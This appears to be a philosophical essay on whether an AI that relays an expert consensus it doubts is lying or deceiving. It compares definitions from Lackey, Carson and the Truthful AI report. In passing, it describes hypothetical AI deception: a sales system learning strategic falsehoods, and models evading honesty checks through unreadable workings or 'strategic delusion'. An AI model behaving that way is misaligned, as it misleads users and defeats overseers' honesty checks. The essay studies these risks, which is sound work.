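# Is an AI deceptive when it reports an expert consensus it doubts? Belief-based and effect-based standards compared

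## What it means to report a consensus one doubts

Consensus-relaying is the practice of answering a question with the position most experts hold because they hold it, whatever the speaker's own assessment. A developer may build a language model to do this on questions where experts largely agree. Usually the model's own assessment of the evidence agrees with the experts' answer, and the policy does not change what it says. Sometimes the two differ, and the model tells the user something that it does not itself find likely. Whether consensus-relaying is dishonest, untruthful or deceptive depends on how those words are defined, and philosophers, AI researchers, developers and legislators define them differently.

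### One question, four replies

A user asks a language model whether p is true, where p is some claim with a yes-or-no answer, say that a certain drug lowers the risk of stroke. Most experts say yes. The model's confidence in p is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its policy, of which the user knows nothing, is to give the consensus answer. It could reply in four ways:

1. **The flat assertion:** "Yes, p."
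2. **The attributed report:** "Most experts hold that p."
3. **The attributed report with the doubt added:** "Most experts hold that p, though I would put it at about 30 per cent."
4. **Declining to answer.**

The first two replies carry out the policy, the third carries it out and adds something, and the fourth departs from it.

A model with a confidence of 0.3 in p does not know that p is false. If its confidence is well calibrated, about three in ten of the claims it rates at 0.3 are true. The experts may be right about the drug and the model wrong, or the reverse, and the model would say the same thing in both cases.

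### Credence and belief

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Everyday belief is coarser, since a person either believes a claim, disbelieves it, or withholds judgement. *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson 2020) sets out the rival accounts of how the two connect. The simplest is the threshold view, which holds that to believe a claim is to have a credence in it above some threshold, often placed between 0.5 and 1. *Philosophy Without Belief* (Barnett 2019) uses a threshold of 0.75 for illustration.

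The threshold view faces well-known objections. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose is warranted, yet many philosophers deny that the ticket's holder should believe outright that it will lose. Some also think that belief and credence are separate states, so a person could believe a claim while giving it a low credence. These disputes make little difference to the example. The model does not believe p, because its credence of 0.3 is below any threshold of 0.5 or higher, and nothing in the case suggests that it has a separate belief in p that its credence doesn't reflect.

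It is less clear whether the AI believes that p is false. If its credences are coherent, its credence in not-p is 0.7. It therefore disbelieves p if the threshold for belief is 0.6, but merely withholds judgement on Barnett's threshold of 0.75. So a rule against asserting what one *disbelieves* is weaker than a rule against asserting what one *does not believe*, and the flat assertion could comply with the first while breaking the second.

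All this assumes that a language model has credences. It does contain probabilities, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these concern the next token (the next word or piece of a word), not the strength of any belief. The two differ by design in the example, where the policy makes "yes" a very likely next word while the credence in p stays at 0.3. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street judged it plausible that models have credences but found the evidence inconclusive. They also warned that the usual techniques for measuring credences might be inaccurate even if credences exist.

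Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tried to predict some of a model's answers from a single number, between 0 and 1, that they had inferred from its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and the probabilities that the models stated in words were fairly good measures of the underlying number. This gives the figure of 0.3 a definite sense, as the number that best predicts how the model would estimate, decide and bet on p where no policy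 dictates the answer. It does not show that a model's believing involves anything more than such regularities. Smolin and Wilder also found that the number changes as a model reasons, so the relevant credence here is the one the model has when it replies.

### Own reading and overall credence

A figure of 0.3 could still be either the model's own reading or its overall credence. Its own reading is its confidence based on the evidence it has assessed itself (the trials, the statistics and the proposed mechanism). Its overall credence also takes into account what the experts think, since expert opinion is evidence too, and often very good evidence.

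Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should nearly always adopt the credence an outsider would reach by weighing everyone's opinions, without favouring their own. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have discussed every consideration, but still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and should settle on 0.6. Lewis holds that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because a view is no likelier to be right just because it is one's own. He adds that people should move further towards the other party when that party knows more. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, describes a less drastic adjustment. Going by the arguments alone, a student is 0.95 confident of one answer to a puzzle in decision theory.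 The student then learns that a little over 70 per cent of specialists agree and over 20 per cent favour the rival answer, and drops to 0.75.

The model's credence in p, from its own reading of the trials, is 0.3. It then learns that five experts, whom it regards as its equals, each have a credence of 0.9. Lewis's averaging gives it a new credence of (0.3 + 5 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.8, so it no longer doubts p. If it now answers "Yes, p", the answer is sincere, although its own reading of the trials is still against the drug.

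That state is coherent. *Six Roles for Inclination* (Barnett, 2024) calls the leftover judgement an inclination, meaning a judgement based on one's own assessment of the core evidence, with other people's opinions set aside. Ash, a member of a logic team, works through a problem and gets p, then sees that her strongest teammate got not-p. She concludes that not-p is probably correct, and even that the problem itself probably supports not-p, since a logic problem always supports its right answer. She still gets p when she repeats the steps, but her only belief about the answer is that it is probably not-p.

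A model can therefore report a consensus that its own reading contradicts without doubting that consensus overall, and many apparent cases of doubt may be of this kind. If the model counted those five experts as equals, its overall credence would be 0.75 even if its own reading were 0. To stay at 0.3, it must give them much less weight. It might do so because it has data they have not seen. It might also know that they copied one another, which *In defence of epistemic modesty* treats as a real hazard. Suppose Beatrice moves to 0.6 out of respect for Adam and announces that figure. A third judge, Charlie, whose own reading is 0.4, averages what he hears with his own view and arrives at 0.6. The average of the three independent readings is about 0.53, but Charlie has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis is still suspicious of people who claim such exemptions, and thinks most mavericks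 with supposedly new evidence are mistaken. A model might be mistaken in the same way, but the example requires only that it doubts the consensus, wisely or not.

From here on, "doubt" means a low overall credence, except where it appears with the words "on its own reading". The model in the example has a credence of 0.3 after taking the experts' views into account.

The model's own reading is still useful. Lewis thinks it is usually more helpful to announce than the overall figure, because other people can combine it with their own readings without counting anyone twice. In Barnett's example, Ash's strongest teammate is right 90 per cent of the time and each of the other four players 75 per cent, with independent errors. If everyone copies the strongest player, the team scores 90 per cent, but if they each vote for their own answer, it scores about 93. So a model whose overall confidence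 in p is 0.8 can sincerely say "p", but may still be withholding useful information if it says nothing else.

### What each reply asserts and what it implies

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* reports Max Black and Donald Davidson's proposal that a speaker who asserts p also represents herself as believing p. The usual sign of this is that "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds odd, even though both halves could be true at once. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule governing assertion is to assert only what one believes, only what is true, only what one is justified in believing, or only what one knows.

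The flat reply asserts p, while the attributed report asserts that most experts hold that p. In the example, that second claim is true and the model believes it. This is why the third reply, "Most experts hold that p, but I doubt it", sounds normal, whereas "p, but I doubt it" sounds odd.

Speakers also convey things they do not assert. The philosopher Paul Grice, who first studied this systematically, used the term "implicature" for meaning one thing by saying another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." She means that she is not going, though she has not said so. If she does have to work but knows that she is going anyway, she may be guilty of misleading Alan, but she has not lied to him.

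The attributed report can work like Barb's answer. When the user asks whether p is true, a reply about what experts think is relevant mainly as a way of saying yes. (It would not suggest this if the user had asked what experts think.) The user might instead infer that the model has no view of its own, just as answering "some athletes smoke" when asked whether all of them do can suggest that the speaker doesn't know. Both inferences would be wrong about a model that assigns p a probability of 0.3. A speaker can cancel implicatures of this kind. Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early." Similarly, the doubt expressed in the third reply blocks both inferences.

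Declining to answer asserts nothing about p, though a user may still draw conclusions from it. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that a speaker who says only what they believe can still be dishonest by withholding information that the conversation calls for. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust the agent to cooperate with them. The same words can therefore be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. In their example, Moritz tells two friends that a meeting is at 16.15. Kin knows that he means 16.30 and is allowing for Bella's habitual lateness, but Bella does not. The user in the example is in Bella's position because they do not know the model's policy. A user who did know it could, like Kin, understand what was meant and take "Yes, p" as shorthand for what the experts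 think.

### Four kinds of standard

Nejati-Mehr and her co-authors argue against the way AI researchers commonly use the word "honesty". Researchers usually mean a belief-based standard, which a speaker breaks by asserting what she does not believe. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses "truthfulness" for a truth-based standard, which a speaker breaks by stating falsehoods, whatever she believes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes an intent-based definition of deception as a standard view in philosophy. On that definition, a speaker deceives only by causing a false belief on purpose. An effect-based definition, such as the one in the survey *AI Deception* (2025), depends on the false beliefs that a system's behaviour produces in its recipients, and requires no proof that the system intended them.

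The dispute also involves truth and intent, which people often leave out by framing it as a choice between the speaker's belief and the effect on the listener. Changing one detail of the example at a time shows why each needs to be considered separately. Suppose a model with 0.3 credence that the drug works flatly asserts that it does, and the user, who distrusts chatbots, ignores the answer. Whether or not the drug works, the model does not believe what it said and the user has acquired no false belief. But the assertion is true if the drug works and false if it does not, and a truth-based standard depends on that difference.

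Intent can also vary independently of belief and effect. Two models, each with a credence of 0.3 in p, might both say "Yes, p" to trusting users when p is false. One reports the consensus because its developer thinks experts are the safer guide for the public. The other reports it so that the user will hold a false belief about the drug and keep buying it. An intent-based definition distinguishes the two replies by their purpose, even though the models have the same credence and leave users with the same false belief.

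In practice, definitions often combine these elements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes a target to accept a false claim as true while not itself operating as though the claim were true. This definition depends on the truth of the claim, its effect on the listener and the algorithm's behavior, which stands in for the speaker's belief. It does not require intention.

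## The doctor who tells parents what he does not believe

Sebastian is a paediatrician who has researched childhood vaccines extensively, and he knows that the evidence shows no connection between them and autism. His eighteen-month-old daughter becomes withdrawn soon after a vaccination and is diagnosed with autism. He knows that the signs usually appear at about that age, whether or not a child has been vaccinated. But grief and exhaustion gradually cause him to stop believing that there is no connection. When another child's parents ask him about the rumours, he reflects that his doubt probably comes from his distress, and that he owes his patients whatever is most likely to be true. He tells them, "There is no connection between vaccines and autism."

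In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey used this case to argue that a speaker can properly assert what he does not believe. Like the doubting model, Sebastian flatly asserts the experts' position without believing it. If he does nothing wrong, perhaps the model doesn't either.

### Selfless assertion

Stella, another of Lackey's speakers, is a schoolteacher who believes, as part of her Christian faith, that creationism is true and evolutionary theory false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that she holds her view on faith alone. She thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?* (Gaszczyk 2019) also discusses Lackey's case of Martin, a juror with a racist upbringing. Martin cannot shake the belief that a black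 defendant is guilty of rape, but he recognizes that no evidence supports it and tells a friend that the man did not do it.

Lackey calls these selfless assertions. The speaker fails to believe p for reasons unrelated to evidence, but knows that all the available evidence strongly supports p and asserts p because of that support.

Lackey was arguing against the view that one should assert only what one knows. On the usual account, knowledge requires belief. Sebastian does not believe what he tells the parents, so he does not know it, yet Lackey thinks it would be unfair to criticise him for saying it. She concludes that the knowledge rule is false and proposes instead that one should assert something only if it is reasonable to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. Sebastian follows this rule, because the vaccine research makes his claim reasonable to believe and he makes the claim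 because of that research.

This rule alone would also let him say, "There is no connection between vaccines and autism, but I don't believe that." McGlynn (2008) describes how Lackey blocks this with a further rule against assertions that the speaker can reasonably expect to mislead in their context. The longer answer might mislead because parents who heard a vaccine researcher express doubt would probably suppose that he had found a flaw in the studies, when his doubt comes only from grief. He avoids giving them this bad evidence by not mentioning his doubt.

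### Whether the doctor lies

An assertion can be proper in Lackey's sense and still be a lie, depending on how lying is defined. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives four conditions for the traditional definition. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is in the cemetery. He thinks Gris is somewhere else, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. Under this definition, Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true and he deceived nobody about where Gris was.

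Sebastian makes a statement to the parents and presumably wants them to believe it, but he does not think it is false. Lackey takes him to be so confused that he withholds judgement, believing neither that there is a link nor that there is none. So he is not lying on the traditional definition. Stella does think her statement is false, and if she wants her pupils to believe it, she meets all four conditions.

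In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan treated lying as a breach of trust. On their definition, a liar asserts p while believing that p is false or not true. A speaker who states p asserts it only if he thinks the conditions justify the listener in believing both that he accepts p and that he means to help convince the listener that he accepts it. A robbery victim who says "I have no money" asserts nothing in this sense, because he thinks the thief has no good reason to take him at his word.

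Thomas Carson's definition requires no intention to deceive. A liar makes a false statement in a setting where making it amounts to guaranteeing its truth, and he thinks it false, thinks it probably false, or simply does not believe it. Carson was prepared to drop the requirement that the statement be false. Whether he does so matters a good deal here, as the verdicts show:

| Definition | Sebastian (withholds judgement) | Stella (disbelieves) | The model (credence of 0.3) |
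|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No lie | Lie, if she wants pupils to believe her | Lie, if 0.7 in not-p counts as disbelief and it intends the user to believe p |
| Chisholm and Feehan | No lie | Lie, if she thinks pupils may take her at her word | Lie, if 0.7 in not-p counts as disbelief and it thinks the user may take it at its word |
| Carson | No lie, since the claim is true | No lie, since the claim is true | Lie if p is false |
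| Carson without falsity | Lie | Lie | Lie |

The model fits Carson's "probably false" condition better than Sebastian does, because a credence of 0.3 in p means thinking p is probably false, while Sebastian has no settled view. The older definitions require outright disbelief, and whether the model's credence counts as disbelief depends on the threshold. The traditional definition also requires an intention, and AI researchers have devised a formal test for this.

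As Gaszczyk notes, selfless assertions count as lies on most recent definitions. Lackey takes this as a reason to reject those definitions. In *Selfless assertions* (2018), she argues that only an account connecting lying with deception can separate Stella and Sebastian from liars. On her account, liars state what they believe to be false and intend to be deceptive, and concealing information from the listener counts as being deceptive. Schäfer (2024), in *It's not a lie if you're not intending to be deceptive*, replies that the distinction between concealing information and merely withholding it does not hold in the classroom, so Stella lies on Lackey's own account. The traditional definition also connects lying with deception, and Stella may well lie on that definition too, so such a connection is not enough to clear her.

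### A true claim and a false belief about the speaker

Deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they end up with a false belief. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, knowing or believing it to be false. Carson's definition is weaker because the speaker only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her by Carson's definition.

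Sebastian deceives nobody about vaccines on either version, because the parents come to believe something true. In that respect he is like Ibbieta. If we drop the falsity requirement from Carson's definition of lying, Sebastian lies to the parents without deceiving them about what they asked.

But the parents probably also come to believe, falsely, that their doctor believes what he said. A flat assertion can leave a listener with this mistake whether or not the claim itself is true. Chisholm and Feehan put this mistake at the centre of lying. In their view, a listener has a right to expect that someone who asserts p believes p, and the falsehood a liar tries to convey is normally about his own mind. Sometimes conveying that falsehood is the speaker's only aim. For example, a crime boss who secretly suspects a henchman of being an informant might tell him that there are no informants in the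 organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does.

Sebastian has no such plan. He wants the parents to be right about vaccines, and their mistake about him is a side effect that he could foresee if he thought about it. If deception must be intentional, he does not deceive them, provided that foreseeing an effect is not the same as intending it. Chisholm and Feehan, however, allow deception to be unintentional. On their broadest definition, a person deceives someone by causing them to acquire a false belief or by letting them go on without a true one. Sebastian then deceives the parents about his state of mind, but they lose very little by it, because his doubt is not evidence about vaccines and knowing of it would not help them decide anything.

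### What readers think the doctor believes

All this assumes that Sebastian lacks the belief. The philosopher John Turri doubted that ordinary readers would agree. For his paper *Selfless Assertions*, he ran four online experiments in which American adults read a version of Sebastian's or Stella's story and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

In his first experiment, Turri removed Lackey's explicit statement that Sebastian neither believes nor knows the claim that there is no connection. Half the readers rated whether "at least on some level" Sebastian believes the claim, and the other half whether he knows it. Everyone then rated whether he should tell the parents this. In the second experiment, Turri left out "at least on some level", in case that phrase had produced the result. In the third, he used Stella's story instead of Sebastian's and asked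 some readers whether she "recognizes" that humans evolved. In the fourth, he stated explicitly in the story that Sebastian does not believe the claim.

| Experiment | Readers | Agreed that the speaker believes, knows or recognises the claim | Agreed that the speaker should assert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sebastian | 99 | 89% | 84% |
| 2. Sebastian, plainer question | 51 | 73% | 67% |
| 3. Stella | 150 | 81% | 87% |
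| 4. Sebastian, lack of belief stated | 50 | 80% (believes), 74% (knows) | 76% |

Turri concluded that readers agree with Lackey about what Sebastian should say but think he believes and knows it. If he does know it, he is not a counterexample to the knowledge rule. But in the last three experiments the average rating for belief or knowledge was only about 4.2, not far above "somewhat agree". Moral feeling may also have affected the verdicts on Stella. About 82 per cent of readers thought it would be bad not to tell schoolchildren that humans evolved, and the worse they thought it, the more strongly they agreed that she should say it.

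Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, objects that the experiments miss Lackey's argument. Lackey stipulated that Sebastian doesn't believe the claim and asked whether he may still assert it, so readers who reject the stipulation have not answered her question. People like Sebastian may be rare, but Tebben thinks they are clearly possible. He gives the example of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe his life will be one of frustration and sorrow. Bruno knows this belief is a symptom. After considering his loving family and steady job, he truthfully tells his wife that a happy future lies ahead of him, but he still believes the opposite because recognising the illness does not cure it.

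Tebben seems right about this, but the experiments are good evidence of what listeners come to believe about the speaker. In the fourth experiment, four-fifths of readers credited Sebastian with the belief, at least on some level, just after reading that he did not have it. Turri connects this with earlier findings that an assertion is a powerful cue to belief, sometimes more powerful than a consistent pattern of behaviour, and that even very young children assume people believe what they say. Real parents, who hear only the assertion, would have even less reason to suspect doubt. So a false belief about the speaker's mind is probably the normal result of a selfless assertion. How far this carries over to a chatbot is uncertain, since Turri's readers were judging human beings, and the story told them that Sebastian appreciated the evidence.

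### Speaking for a profession

When Sebastian advises parents in his surgery, he may be speaking for medicine rather than for himself. An advertising copywriter who writes "this toothpaste will freshen your breath" is making the company's claim, not his own. Turri suggested in earlier work that Stella likewise speaks for the educational establishment. Schäfer prefers this reading of Stella's case because it preserves her integrity and trustworthiness, which matter especially when pupils depend on a teacher who knows far more than they do.

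Tebben grants that the reading is plausible for Lackey's original stories, in which the speakers have official roles, but he denies that the role is essential. Stella might desperately wish she could believe in evolution, regard her faith as a failing, and tell her own children at home that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She isn't speaking on anyone else's behalf there, and neither is Bruno when he reassures his wife.

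Ivan Milić similarly proposes that Stella speaks for herself but asserts something weaker than her words suggest, namely that *according to the best available evidence* humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She believes this weaker claim, so she is sincere. Milić identifies what a speaker has asserted by what she would have to defend if challenged, and he thinks Stella would have to defend only the weaker claim.

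Gaszczyk finds this too convenient, because a listener normally takes "p" to mean p. If a meteorologist says that it is raining, her friends may understand her to be reporting the data, but a stranger who overhears her will think she is simply saying that it is raining. Even a listener who suspects an unspoken qualification can't tell whether it is "according to the best evidence" or "as far as I know", which commit the speaker to different things. Nothing in Martin's chat with a friend outside the courthouse signals a qualification either. Gaszczyk adds that young pupils might well feel cheated if they discovered that their teacher did not believe the lesson.

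Both proposals depend on what the listener can tell. Television viewers know that an advertisement presents the message of the company that paid for it. Likewise, the parents won't form a false belief about Sebastian's own view if they know he is giving them the profession's. If they don't know this, they will take the view as his own, even if he privately thinks of himself as a spokesman.

Experts can properly pass on what their colleagues have found. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) argues that scientific work is so divided up that experts inevitably, and often, assert things they know only at second hand. But an expert who repeats a colleague's finding normally believes it.

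### Scientists who doubt their own papers

Science might seem to offer a clearer precedent. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that researchers may publish conclusions they do not believe. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. In 1908 he wrote to *Nature* of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. But in a private letter of 1910 he called his theory only the best model available for the moment and said he had no right to claim more. Experiments in 1912 refuted him, but by then the dispute had stimulated much useful research.

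Bragg's letter shows caution about his theory more than disbelief in it, so he is a weaker example than Sebastian. Dang and Bright also argue that research advances when different people pursue rival ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong, and that a scientist who knows this history may reasonably doubt her own result. If she had to believe what she publishes, she would have to stay silent or deceive herself. They propose instead that her conclusion should be one she would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her latest study, properly done, and the literature her field expects her to consult. They note that others, including Plakias, have defended a similar freedom for philosophers.

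The freedom applies to papers written for other specialists, who know how to read them. Dang and Bright hold that statements to policy-makers and the general public, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, are subject to a different standard. The philosopher Stephen John goes further, arguing that scientists need not be sincere or honest even when they address the public.

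A chatbot's user is much more like a member of the public than a fellow specialist. Dang and Bright want scientists to be free to put forward conclusions that the rest of the evidence does not favour, so that colleagues can test them. This reason for the freedom also counts against relaying the consensus, because a model that does so withholds its dissenting assessment.

### From the doctor to the doubting model

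The model's flat assertion of p is not a selfless assertion in Lackey's sense. Sebastian thinks the evidence supports what he says, whereas the model has a credence of 0.3 in p after weighing the trials and the experts' opinions. Its failure to believe p is therefore due to evidence, and it cannot be asserting p because it finds p well supported.

Lackey's rule might still permit the model to say that the drug works, depending on whose evidence must make that claim reasonable to believe. A user who knows only that most experts say the drug works can reasonably believe it, but the model has further evidence that makes the belief unreasonable. If only the user's evidence counted, a doctor who had seen an unpublished trial showing that a drug was dangerous could properly tell patients it was safe, as long as the published literature supported that claim. The rule is plausible only if it concerns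 the speaker's evidence, and in that case the model violates it.

Tebben's example of Leroy is closer to the model's case. Leroy surveys all the evidence on p, decides that it shows p to be false, and asserts p anyway. Tebben holds that knowledge requires commitment to the truth of a claim rather than belief in it, so he can say that Stella knows what she teaches. Leroy also makes this commitment, but he does not know that p because he has no justification for p. Unlike Leroy, the model has a policy behind its answer, and that policy may have a good rationale, but the model has already counted the experts' agreement in reaching 0.3.

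Tebben thinks Stella can answer the charge of insincerity by showing that her testimony is more reliable than her beliefs. The same defence may work for a model whose consensus answers are right more often than its own assessments. That depends on the model's calibration. If the model is well calibrated, saying "yes" to every claim it rates at 0.3 will be wrong about seven times in ten. Suppose instead that the developer's records show that nine in ten of those claims are true. Saying "yes" then serves users well. A model that learned of the records and took them into account would raise its credence to about 0.9, and its "yes" would be sincere. If it accepted the records but its credence stayed at 0.3 through some quirk of training, it would be in much the same position as Sebastian or Bruno.

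The idea that the speaker represents a profession also still applies, because a spokesman can report his profession's view whatever he thinks of the evidence. But Milić's qualification needs to change. The model believes that p is true according to most experts, not according to the best available evidence. The user has to be able to tell that the model means only what most experts think, which an attributed report makes explicit.

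The false belief about what the speaker thinks matters more in the model's case than in Sebastian's. Hearing of Sebastian's doubt would teach the parents nothing about vaccines and might mislead them. The model's doubt is a judgement about the drug, and unless the model is badly calibrated, that judgement is useful to a user deciding whether to take it. Under Lackey's rule against misleading assertions, Sebastian should therefore leave his doubt out, while the model has a reason to include its own.

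## The Truthful AI proposal: avoiding falsehoods whatever the speaker believes

Most of the objections to the doubting model's "Yes, p" depend on what the model believes. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report by Evans and colleagues, proposed a rule for AI systems that does not. Under this rule, anyone checking a system would compare its statements with the facts rather than with its beliefs. AI researchers still use the report's distinction between honesty and truthfulness.

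Evans and colleagues left the speaker's beliefs out of their standard partly for practical reasons. Laws against lying and fraud often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a language model. A single system could also tell millions of people different falsehoods, each tailored to the listener. A sales system that learns from purchases may learn to make false claims simply because they increase sales, whether or not it has anything that could be called a belief. Evans and colleagues count such claims as lies, because they define an AI's lie as a false statement strategically selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no selection for truth.

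### Truthful, honest and undeluded

The report defines three properties in logical notation. S stands for any statement, ∀S means "for every S", and A ⇒ B means "if A, then B".

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)) | Everything the system states is true |
| Honest | ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)) | The system believes everything it states |
| Undeluded | ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S)) | Everything the system believes is true |

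A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. But a truthful system need not be honest or undeluded, since it may state truths it does not believe and hold false beliefs it never states. The doubting model's "Yes, p" is not honest whether or not the drug works, and it is truthful only if the drug does work.

These are the strictest versions. Since no system can say much without ever being wrong, Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They still require an honest system never to contradict its own beliefs, because that might be achievable. They point out that a system that has no beliefs and says nothing has all three properties, so developers also need to aim for useful answers.

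### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

Nobody could enforce a rule against all falsehoods, because people often do not yet know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore begin with suspected falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounds. A claim that is more likely true than false may still be unacceptable if the system presents it as settled.

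It would be unfair to penalise a system for saying that the drug worked if all the available information suggested it did, even if the drug later proved useless. The rule therefore covers only negligent falsehoods, meaning those that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The people judging a statement would consider what information the system could get, how well AI of its day understood the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in the field. They would ignore why the system made the statement. They would also ignore how capable that particular system was, since otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one.

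This standard is deliberately narrow. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of their knowledge. But they think broad truthfulness is too vague to enforce, because developers would not know what they had to do. Under the narrow standard, a system can nearly always stay silent, and it does not matter how a particular listener interprets its words.

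### Who decides what is false

Someone still has to decide which statements are likely to be false. The report calls them evaluators and leaves open who they should be. They could be a small panel of experts, a large and scattered group like Wikipedia's editors or the traders in a prediction market, or AI systems working with people.

In one version of the scheme, evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Developers then train benchmark AI systems to approximate these scores, to measure what AI at the time can recognise. A statement is a negligent falsehood if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems score it below a set threshold.

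Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The evaluators consult the experts and give "Yes, p" a score of 0.9, and the benchmark systems give it 0.85. The evaluators find no violation, and they do not consider the model's own credence of 0.3 in p.

Suppose a later trial shows the drug to be useless. Evaluators may use evidence from after the statement, so they lower their score to 0.05. Whether the model was negligent then depends on the benchmark systems. The model's doubt suggests that an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. But the benchmark systems learned to predict the scores of evaluators who followed the experts, so they probably still score "Yes, p" at about 0.85. The model is again not judged negligent, although it had rated p at only 0.3.

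The report's other test for negligence compares a statement with what similar AI systems would say in the same situation. If a system selling hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, and almost every comparable system would have given a more accurate answer or admitted that it didn't know, the claim is negligent. This test fails if every developer has its system relay the expert consensus, because the comparable systems will also say "Yes, p". Evans and colleagues recognise that systems with similar incentives may all make the same false statements. They suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though this could be expensive.

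Declining to answer passes easily, and so does the attributed report, since most experts do hold that p. The attributed report would probably pass even if evaluators allowed for users who hear it as a plain "yes". Truthful AI proposes that evaluators weight each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If three in ten users take "Most experts hold that p" to mean p, and p itself now scores 0.05, the weighted score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, which is still above the threshold.

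### The case against enforcing honesty alone

Evans and colleagues had three main objections to relying on honesty. The most obvious is that beliefs are hard to verify. A developer who wanted a system that was free to lie could build one whose workings nobody could interpret. Training might also produce such a system unintentionally, if evading the honesty check earned it more reward. Regulators could refuse to certify designs whose beliefs they couldn't read, but this would restrict developers and might discourage many from taking part.

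It can also be unclear whose beliefs matter. Truthful AI compares a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that her colleagues know to be false. A developer could build a consensus-relaying system in which one component looks up what the experts think and writes the answer, while another assesses the trials and estimates the probability of p at 0.3. The first component doesn't use that estimate. It is hard to say whether this system believes p, but evaluators can still ask whether p is true.

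The third objection is that a system can satisfy a rule of honesty by changing its beliefs to fit its statements. Suppose a developer rewards the model both for giving the consensus answer and for passing a check that it believes what it says. A model with a credence of 0.3 in p can earn only one of these rewards, but with a credence of 0.9 it can earn both. Training therefore pushes the credence up, even without new evidence about the drug. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. They warn that a developer could also induce it deliberately, perhaps so that the model holds the false belief only when doing so would mislead users.

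An honesty check might not distinguish a belief changed by the reward from a reasonable change of mind, such as moving from 0.3 to 0.8 confidence in a claim after learning what five well-informed experts think. A check on the model's current beliefs would not show what had changed them.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that strategic delusion is a problem only for a thin definition of honesty. In their example, a detective named Cooper cannot lie but wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe the earth is flat, passes the test and learns the society's secrets. His statements at the meeting are honest when considered alone, but they are part of a longer deception he planned before taking the pill. An agent trained always to act honestly would not begin such a plan.

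This reply works for a system that sets out to change its own beliefs. But unlike Cooper, a model whose training raised its credence in p had no plan. If the developer planned the change, the developer was dishonest. If nobody planned it, the model's answer isn't part of a larger act of deception, but users still receive a confident answer that the evidence does not support. A truth-based rule covers both situations as long as evaluators can tell that p is false, which they usually can't if the experts share the mistake.

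### Does truthfulness guarantee honesty?

*Truthful AI* states that a fully truthful system "is almost guaranteed to be honest". This is plausible if a system can reliably state truths only by recognising them as true. But a model that relays expert consensus can also do so by repeating what accurate experts say. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions this way, the experts are right about all of them, and the model doubts 40 of the answers it gives. Those 40 answers are dishonest even though they are true.

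In this example, however, all 40 of the model's doubts were mistaken. A model with better judgement could not produce the same result. If a system is well calibrated on the claims it states, and it states many claims in which it has credence c, a fraction 1 − c of those claims will be false. A fully truthful system states no falsehoods, so c must be 1. A system that is both fully truthful and well calibrated therefore states only what it is certain of, and Evans and colleagues are right about such a system.

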